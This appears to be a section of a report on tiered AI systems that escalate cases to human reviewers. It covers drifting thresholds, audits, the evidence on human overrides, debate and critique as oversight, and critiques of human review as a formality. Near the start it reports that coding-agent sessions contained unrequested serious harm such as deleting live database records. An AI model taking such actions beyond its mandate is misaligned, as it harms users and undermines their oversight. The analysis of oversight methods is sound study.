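Anthropic came closer to such a check. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

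These records come from real work, but users chose the mode themselves. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm, and part of the difference between modes comes from the work rather than the reviewer. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged one mode more readily than the other. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and have graders who don't know the mode assess a sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

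## Records of escalation rates and thresholds that changed after deployment

After a distribution shift, an old threshold may no longer work as intended. New kinds of cases may arrive, such as questions about a product launched last week. A developer may update the model, so that the same answer gets a different score. A hospital may replace a scanner. Users also adapt, for example by padding their requests once they learn that long ones go to a better model. The statistical guarantees available for three-tier systems assume that no such changes occur.

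### What a small shift in scores does

Suppose a system's confidence scores follow a standard normal curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of −1.645 then escalates the lowest 5%. If the scores shift and the threshold stays put, the escalation rate changes a good deal:

| Change in the scores | Escalation rate | Cases sent to people, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 500 |
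| Fall by half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 1,260 |
| Rise by half a standard deviation | 1.6% | 160 |

When scores fall, the number of cases sent to people more than doubles. At $5 a review, the average cost per case rises from $0.25 to $0.63, so the change will be noticed.

A rise in the model's confidence is harder to notice. If the model has become overconfident, the system now accepts its answers in 340 cases that people would previously have reviewed. If 30% of those answers are wrong, the system accepts 102 more errors. The operator sees a shorter queue, faster answers and lower costs, the same figures that a real improvement in the model would produce.

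Errors can also increase while the escalation rate stays the same. For example, if a shop changes its refund policy and the model keeps giving the old answer with the same confidence, those answers are all wrong, but the system still escalates 5% of questions.

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) describes a cascade whose escalation rate fell as its accuracy fell. The cascade passed images from a small classifier to a larger one using a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7. On clean images in ten categories, it was right 92% of the time and escalated 50.5% of images. On sequences of images that grew steadily more blurred, snowy or noisy, accuracy dropped to 80–85% and escalation to 34–39%. The cascade's answers also changed less from one frame to the next, which would have misled an operator who took stable answers as a sign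 that the system was working well.

Sudden damage to the pictures caused different failures. Under mild noise, the larger classifier alone was still right 84% of the time, but the smaller one's confidence no longer indicated which of its answers were wrong. Mitra and colleagues estimate that this lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points. With 100 categories and heavy noise, both classifiers were right only about 10% of the time, and no threshold could have helped. Both classifiers were small and the damage was artificial, so the figures are a poor guide to how language models' confidence would shift.

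### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software alerts clinicians, a form of escalation, when a patient's risk score rises to a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The threshold was 6 throughout, with at most one alert per patient per day.

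| Week | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks into the pandemic, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients and 43% more alerts than three weeks before it. At the old rate per patient, the remaining patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day. On a normal curve, the rise in the alert rate corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation, the same as in the worked example.

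Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified. But nurses said there were too many, so the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020. This reduced the escalation rate to zero at a time when more patients than usual may have needed attention.

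### Mammography software and machines

The cause of a similar jump was much clearer in a breast-screening service in northeast Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial AI on three years of the service's past mammograms, which came from a model of machine the AI had not been evaluated on before. At the threshold fixed in advance, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. The vendor then used local scans to set a new threshold.

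Even with the new threshold, the AI's recall rate jumped partway through the period on each of four machines. The jumps came on different dates, each coinciding with an upgrade of that machine's software. The monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% with the new. The AI had not changed, and the women screened apparently had not either, because the first radiologist's monthly recall rate stayed in much the same range, 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrades and 2.5% to 7.9% after. Setting a separate threshold for each software version lowered the AI's overall recall rate to 13.0%, and it still flagged 91% of the cancers found at screening.

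Google's mammography AI had a similar problem when it was run on newer scans. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set its thresholds using scans from around 2016, then ran it at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24 without letting it affect anyone's care. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first radiologist's.

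| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: radiologist | Service 2: AI | Service 2: radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| After adjustment | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AUROC was 0.98 both on the old scans and in the new deployment. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even if many more scores then cross the threshold. A developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem. Moving the threshold was a reasonable repair because the ranking was stable.

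Kelly and colleagues adjusted the thresholds after about two weeks based on recall rates, because they didn't yet know which women would turn out to have cancer. The study found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, too few to reveal a modest change in missed cancers. The shift had several causes. In the older scans, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. The mix of cases also differed, and the radiologists had become more reluctant to recall women, which changed the standard of comparison.

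One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of machine, but each threshold is then based on fewer cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared general and device-specific thresholds in a Swiss program with three devices. The data included 22,673 mammograms but only 130 cancers, an average of 43 per device. An operator can also check directly for changed settings before they affect the scores. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) did this across the UK, using images of a standard test object that services already take for quality control.

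### ChatGPT's router

ChatGPT has not passed questions up to people, but its history shows how often the rules for choosing a model can change. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 as a single system that switched automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the switch broke for part of a day and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. The fault apparently left hard questions with the fast model. Altman also said that OpenAI was changing the decision boundary, which acts as a threshold between the two models.

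Willison (2025) quotes figures from Altman showing that the share of users who used reasoning models on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These are shares of users, so the escalation rate per message could be far lower. For example, if every free user sent ten messages a day and the router picked messages independently, escalating 0.7% of messages would give about 7% of free users a reasoning model at least once a day.

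OpenAI changed the routing several more times:

- **September 2025.** The company was testing a second kind of routing, for sensitive and emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that Willison reproduces that the system decided message by message.
- **October 2025.** OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that the fast model now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did, so the router began sending such messages to the fast one.
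- **December 2025.** OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for users of the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. They could still select it by hand.
- **June 2026.** Paying users got a setting to turn automatic switching on or off.
- **August 2026.** OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider with which paying users choose how much the model reasons, and a "Think" button for free users.

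The October change fits the theory of escalation, in which a costlier model is worth calling only if it does better on the case. For the August update, OpenAI reports that in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, the share of answers with a factual mistake was about 62% lower with GPT‑5.6 Luna, the new default model for free users, than with GPT‑5.5 Instant. That figure compares two models, so it can't show whether people get better answers when they choose the amount of reasoning themselves.

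Letting users decide has a clear advantage because they know how much a wrong answer would harm them, but few may bother. Under the old menu, fewer than one free user in 100 chose a reasoning model on a given day. Automatic choice has since returned in another product. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reports that OpenAI's Dots agents pick a model for each task and can use several for one job.

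A provider can also change what a setting does without renaming it. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long its model reasoned at the "Extended" level, and restored the original length 25 days later. During that time, an operator who had tested a cascade in December with that level as the strong tier would have been running a weaker system than the one they had tested.

### Choosing a model on old cases

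The best choice of model may also change when the cases change. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this with 44 models and 393 requests meant to provoke harmful answers. They picked the model that gave the fewest harmful answers on one part of the requests and tested it on the rest. When both parts covered the same categories of request, its rate of harmful answers on the new requests was 3.1 percentage points higher than the best model's rate on those requests. When the new requests came from other categories, the gap was 11.3 points.

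A trained router didn't help much. On new categories, it gave harmful answers 3.1 points less often than the single model picked in advance, or 0.7 points less often when it had only two models to choose from. In most comparisons, it sent every new request to the model that had looked best on the old ones. It is also unclear whether a router built for one pair of models still works after someone replaces either model. Pishehvar and colleagues, whose tests separated question difficulty from real signs of error, did not check this.

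### Fixed thresholds, fixed rates and online adjustment

An operator can respond to drift by keeping the threshold, by keeping the escalation rate, or by moving the threshold according to observed errors. To keep the rate at 5%, the system escalates any case that scores below the lowest 5% of recent scores. Which response works depends on what has changed:

| What changed | Fixed threshold | Fixed escalation rate | Adjustment from observed errors |
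|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fell, accuracy didn't | Too many reviews | About right | Returns to about right |
| Scores fell because cases got harder | More reviews, as intended | Too few reviews | More reviews |
| Scores rose, accuracy didn't | Too few reviews | About right | More reviews once errors come to light |
| Accuracy fell, scores didn't | No response | No response | More reviews once errors come to light |

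A fixed rate would have suited the Scottish service, where new software raised the scores but the women being screened had not changed. In the sepsis records, it would have cut alerts from 953 a day to about 620 just as the average patient got sicker. The operator therefore needs to know why the scores changed, and rerunning the current system on a stored set of cases can help. If those cases now score differently, the model or its software is the cause; otherwise, the cause is probably the new cases or the equipment that records them. Comparing the scores with people's own decisions, such as the Scottish radiologists' recall rate, gives similar evidence.

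The best-known method of online adjustment comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It applies to forecasts that give a set of possible answers. If the truth falls outside the set, the method makes later sets a little wider, and if the truth falls inside, it makes them slightly narrower. The same arithmetic can move an escalation threshold. Suppose an operator wants accepted errors to be at most 2% of all cases and updates the threshold after each case:

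new threshold = old threshold + 0.01 × (error − 0.02),

where error is 1 if the system accepted a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Each accepted error raises the threshold by 0.0098, and every other case lowers it by 0.0002, to a minimum of zero. The two movements balance when one case in 50 is an accepted error.

This guarantees a limit on the wrong answers the system accepts, whatever the cases are and however much they or the models change. Once the threshold is above 1, the system escalates everything and can't accept another wrong answer, so the threshold never gets past about 1.01. If it starts at 0.90, it can rise by at most 0.11, which is the effect of 11 wrong answers beyond the target. Over 10,000 cases, the system therefore accepts at most about 211 wrong answers, 200 from the 2% target and 11 more.

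*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes such guarantees as weaker than the usual ones because they hold only on average over the whole stream. In the example, 4,500 easy cases in a row without an accepted error would lower the threshold from 0.90 to zero. If hard cases then arrived, the system would accept at least 92 wrong answers before the threshold returned to 0.90. A step of 0.05 instead of 0.01 would cut that to 19, but the threshold would also fluctuate more in normal times. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) lets the step size vary over time. An operator can also keep the threshold from falling below, say, 0.80, though this would cause some unnecessary reviews.

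*ConsRoute* (2026) describes a router that updates its thresholds as queries arrive. When the stream of queries drifted, a version with fixed thresholds slowly lost a little accuracy, while the updating version recovered. The updating version also escalated less when the network connection was poor, which makes sense if the router counts waiting time against escalation. The router in *ParetoBandit* (2026) gives more weight to recent results. When a model silently got worse, it moved traffic to other models and stayed within its budget, while routers without such cost control overshot by up to 6.9 times. Both tests used stored or simulated data, in which the result of each choice was available at once.

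### Learning only from escalated cases

In real use, the right answer is usually known only for the cases that people review. If the operator counts every unreported answer as correct, the adjustment rule fails. Errors in the answers the system accepts are never recorded, so the threshold falls by 0.0002 with each case and reaches zero after 4,500 cases. The system then escalates nothing, and its records show no errors.

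Retraining the confidence score on reviewed cases has a similar weakness. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are about a new product, and the model answers all of them confidently but gets 80 wrong. None of the 200 reaches a person, so none enters the training data. Retraining can improve the score on the 500 cases that people do review, but those cases contain no information about the new product.

The same problem affects measurements of response time. The system in *PACE* (2026) sets its thresholds partly by how quickly its top tier responds, but only requests that reach that tier update the measurement. If looser thresholds keep requests in the lower tiers, the measurement goes out of date. The system therefore also uses the arrival rate of requests, which every request updates.

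*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (Lee and Wong, 2026) proposes *shadow audits*, which measure how every model would have done on a random sample of requests. In the paper's simulation of 4,800 requests, both the requests and the models changed twice. A router that regularly relearned from audits among the latest 700 requests achieved 97% to 98% of the value of one that always knew the models' true average performance. It also did better after the changes than a router that stopped learning after the first 400 requests.

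That simulation audited 28% of requests, which gives about 196 audits in a window of 700. An operator auditing only 1% would need 19,600 requests to collect as many, and the models might change several times in that period. Auditing 28% of requests with $5 human reviews would cost $1.40 per request, more than five times the total cost of the example system at the start. Rates that high are realistic only with cheap or automatic checks.

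### Random audits of accepted cases

A much smaller human audit can still detect a serious problem. The operator picks accepted cases at random and sends them to people as if the system had escalated them. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, the chance that 300 audited cases include at least one error is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

At $5 each, these 300 reviews cost $1,500. If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, that is good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the operator would need to review about 3,000 cases, also with no errors, at a cost of $15,000.

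Measuring an error rate, or detecting a change in it, takes more cases than finding a single error. If an audit of 300 cases finds three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Suppose the rate is normally 1% and the operator investigates whenever an audit of 1,000 cases finds 16 or more errors. The operator then has about an 84% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

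Audits also take time to accumulate. A system that accepts 9,500 cases a day and audits 1% of them completes 95 audits a day, so it needs a little over three days to reach 300 and more than ten to reach 1,000. The audits add $475 a day to the $2,500 the system already spends reviewing the 500 cases it escalates.

The operator can audit some accepted cases more heavily than others, provided every accepted case has a known chance of selection. Suppose people check 5% of the accepted cases that scored just above the threshold and 0.5% of the rest, and find four errors in the first group and one in the second. Each error in the first group represents 20 errors and the one in the second represents 200, so the estimated total is 80 + 200 = 280 errors, of which 200 come from a single case. Heavier auditing near the threshold therefore helps the operator decide whether to move the threshold, but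 it is a poor way to find errors made with high confidence, which requires a larger sample of high-scoring cases.

All of these figures assume that the auditors recognize every error they see. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching at least one error in 300 cases, when 1% of cases contain errors, falls from 95% to 78%. If nobody on the audit team can recognize a certain kind of error, the audit will miss it however large the sample is.

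## Studies of human review when the case is beyond the reviewer

Like auditors, reviewers can't correct an error they don't recognize. As models improve, a larger share of the cases they get wrong are also too hard for people.

Suppose a strong model is right on 70% of the cases it escalates and the reviewer is right on 55%. If the reviewer's answer always replaces the model's, accuracy on those cases falls by 15 percentage points, and the operator also pays for the review. Under the threshold formula, which includes the reviewer's accuracy h, this reviewer's answer should never replace one that has more than a 55% chance of being right.

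The same reviewer can still help by overriding the model only for a reason that someone else could check, such as a cited document that doesn't contain the claim or an input that crashes the program the model wrote. Suppose that in 100 escalated cases, such overrides turn six of the 30 wrong answers into right ones and one of the 70 right answers into a wrong one. Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, although the reviewer working alone would do much worse. At $5 a review, the five extra right answers cost $100 each.

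### When people and AI together do worse than AI alone

The largest body of evidence on whether people override AI well is the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis compares performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

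| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. One set of experiments used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy. With the AI's help they reached 69%, so when people made the final decision, accuracy was 4 points lower than the AI's alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task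 are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Showing people the AI's confidence or its explanation made no significant difference on average, so an operator can't count on fixing the problem by showing reviewers the confidence score.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks were not a representative sample of real work. The experiments also predate current models. AI now does better than people at many more tasks, so the last row of the table probably applies to more systems than it did in 2023.

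### Doctors who override or ignore AI advice

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials from 2024 to 2026 in which doctors with AI help did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

One reason is that doctors leave out good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) tested 101 generalist physicians on cases based on real requests for a specialist's opinion. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two in which they could use GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an AI grader compared the plans with those ratings.

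Physicians scored higher when AI was available, but still lower than many AI systems did alone. Some never used it, and those who consulted GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. They often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice alone. The physicians' own ideas therefore improved on the AI's advice, but choosing which of its recommendations to include lowered their scores on balance.

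That conclusion depends on the scoring, which weights completeness heavily and ignores cost. A plan that includes every suggested test might score well but be more than a clinic could afford. The combined plan is also a calculation rather than a plan that a physician wrote.

Doctors sometimes override an AI for good reasons. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time when working alone and 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. One of them rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a second test had confirmed the diagnosis, which is a kind of override that a colleague could check.

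Reviewers can also abandon correct answers after seeing an AI's. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made their own diagnosis and then saw an AI's. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses, depending on the doctor, but sometimes gave up right ones. A doctor who is right 60% of the time alone, for example, would gain 16 percentage points by correcting 40% of the wrong diagnoses, but would lose that gain by abandoning 27% of the right ones.

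Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the records fit both explanations. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others rejected almost none.

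Among patients scanned again within 30 days after radiologists had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, the radiologists and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the new scans. This doesn't settle who was right about the first scan, because treatment may have cleared the clot in the meantime, and only 3.8% of patients came back for a second scan.

### When the human answer is the faulty one

All of these studies need a correct answer to measure against, which usually comes from people. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3.

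Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these errors, Astra's answer proved right in each of these cases.

This check finds only some of the errors in the answer key. Answers got a second look only when Astra and a specialist disagreed, so nobody would have noticed a mistake they both made. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

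An expert's disagreement with a very accurate model is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right on 98% of problems and the expert on 94%, with independent errors. They disagree on about 8% of problems, and the model is right on three quarters of those. An operator who always sided with the expert would lower accuracy from 98% to 94%. It is better for the expert to go through both solutions after a disagreement, as Chandra and colleagues did.

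A larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem in published tests. Physicists examined apparent errors on six benchmarks. On four of them, they reviewed questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong.

| Source of the apparent error | Four benchmarks | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 | 194 |
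| Grader rejected a right answer | 95 | 95 |
| Model was wrong | 12 | 19 |
| Total | 250 | 308 |

One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. The six-benchmark total is harder to interpret because, on the other two benchmarks, the team audited questions regardless of the model's answer and couldn't count the grader's mistakes. Neither column gives the model's overall error rate, since most of the questions were audited only because the model seemed to have failed.

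In medicine, reviewers may not agree on the right answer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that physicians agreed with one another with a kappa of only 0.26 when judging whether a colleague's work contained an error. Two AI graders agreed with the physicians slightly more, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.31. An operator who escalates such a case to one doctor might get a different answer from another.

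### Critiques

If reviewers can't solve a case themselves, another model might point out where the answer fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews early results in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (2022) and computer code (2024), although the critics sometimes invented problems.

Current AI critics also miss real flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on two versions of each proposed machine-learning experiment, one with a single planted flaw. The models failed to pick the sound version in many pairs, and their choices depended on which version came first. Real proposals should be harder to judge, because they can have several weaknesses and no flawless version for comparison.

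A critique can also replace the reviewer's judgment instead of informing it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a research paper with the help of the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The research paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but if a shared critique does make reviewers' ratings more alike, their agreement is no longer independent support for the verdict.

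The study closest to a tiered system is *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which an AI checked factual claims and people rated only those on which it had low confidence. This division was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. The researchers then tested ten ways of helping people with their share of the claims. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much, while showing only the search results and evidence led them to trust it more appropriately. An operator can easily show only this material, since the system has already collected it.

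### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. The first experiments, in 2018, used simple image classification. By 2024, researchers had found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote. Gains were smaller when the judge saw everything the debaters saw, according to a history by Elasky and colleagues. Human reviewers are often in a similar position to those judges, with all the evidence on the screen but without the skill to assess it.

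Later studies with human judges disagree. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they heard from a single AI adviser. But with debate, AI judges given human-like profiles were 78.5% accurate and people were 70.1% accurate, which weakens the case for using people as judges.

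*Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall benefit from the protocols it tested. Its result may differ from earlier ones because it used a different baseline. Many earlier experiments compared debate with an adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. This study compared its protocols with consulting a strong model that gave its best answer, which is how people normally use one. It tested only simple protocols and questions with two possible answers.

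In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which left them wrong more than 40% of the time. The lower figure reflects what the judges believed before the debate, so the result doesn't show that debate works better than a plain explanation. The paper also reports a gain on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but it was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

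Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps AI judges. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, another model of the same kind criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this judge with one that heard only from the proposer, using a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
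|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. For example, the critic might name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated the objection as one more opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

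Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. A single critique gave most of the benefit with less computing, so an operator could start with one critique. It is uncertain whether human judges would respond the same way, or whether the method works where nobody can run a test.

### Smaller checks and machine-checked proofs

A reviewer who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyzes a person who questions a model in rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim passes one round at most 40% of the time and five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time. But if every mistake in checking a true claim leads to its rejection, 41% of true claims fail at least one of the five rounds.

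The rounds aren't independent if the same misunderstanding affects all of them. Correct parts can also be combined into a wrong answer. In one problem from Ansari and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts it correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of 192. A reviewer who checked only the three numbers would have approved the answer. Someone who couldn't do the physics but reread the question might have caught the mistake.

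Formal proof removes most of the reviewer's work in mathematics. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so a reviewer doesn't have to follow the argument, however long it is. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Most escalated cases, such as a refund request or a treatment decision, have no formal statement to prove.

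### What people add apart from accuracy

Some decisions need a person even if the model's answers are more accurate. One of Wu and colleagues' cases describes a woman with advanced melanoma who wants to continue immunotherapy after a severe reaction to it. A model may estimate the danger better than her doctor, but it can't consent to the treatment for her. Similarly, only the user of a coding assistant can authorize it to delete files.

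People also know what they want, which a request may not state. Chandra and colleagues had the impression that current agents, when asked for new physics problems, concentrate on details that physicists might find uninteresting. They also thought the agents were poor at switching from a problem that was too hard to a related one that was easier and just as interesting. They did not measure either tendency.

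*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI* cites a study in which doctors produced more practical and cost-effective plans than a conversational AI. A doctor may know local facts that the AI lacks, such as that the nearest scanner is three hours away or that a patient has stopped taking a drug. An operator could put such facts into the system, but only after someone has realized they matter.

A person can also be held responsible for a decision. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that automation favors whatever is easy to count. *Judge AI* (2026) shows how hard it is to score such considerations. A language model decided cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions, and it followed the law more accurately than they did. In this respect it resembled law students,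 whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. Whether its decisions were better depends on how much discretion judges should use, which an accuracy score can't determine.

### The cryptographers' panel

Anthropic used an internal Claude model to study lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. The most prominent result was a faster quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind these methods. Lean had checked the proofs, but in November 2026 a group of cryptographers still had to judge what they meant for systems in use.

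Anthropic shared the results with several of the cryptographers on November 16. Two weeks later, their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which covers ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. CIRG found that the attack would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of these standards. That is far more computation than the best earlier attacks need, and those are already impractical.

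The theorem describes what happens as each component of the system grows. But the standards fix the size of each component at 256 and increase security by using more components, so the proof could be correct without threatening the standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, also concludes that the results don't break lattice cryptography.

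CIRG then had to decide whether to advise waiting before adopting the new standards, a question the proofs could not settle. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but waiting would leave people with older encryption that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. The panel therefore advised organizations to continue the switch, choose the highest security level they can support and make each encryption method easy to replace.

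Rumors that AI had broken encryption spread for days before the results appeared. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, draws on the episode to argue that responsible communication about such findings sometimes means waiting.

The panel is a good example of a last tier with its own task, but it doesn't show that people did that task better than an AI would have. The cryptographers used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate its cost. Nobody compared their advice with an AI's, and later attacks may prove their assessment wrong. The cryptographers also had two weeks and deep knowledge of the standards, which few reviewers of escalated cases have.

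### Whether human review becomes a formality

Critics object that a person at the top often provides only the appearance of control. In 2022, Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

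Later evidence supports the first point. Walter (2023) cites Green's work and an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. In another experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Approval fatigue among users of coding assistants is another example. Yet Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI.

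Green's second point depends on whether an agency would use the algorithm without the human review requirement. If it would, a reviewer who catches one error in ten is a small improvement. If the algorithm gets approved only because of the promise of human review, the same reviewer may do more harm than good, because the other nine errors would not have happened without that promise.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before starting. Walter similarly argues for using human monitors only where tests have shown they prevent harm in the case at hand.

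An operator can test how well reviewers catch errors by slipping cases with known answers into their queue. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the strong model makes, and these are hard to collect when experts miss them too.

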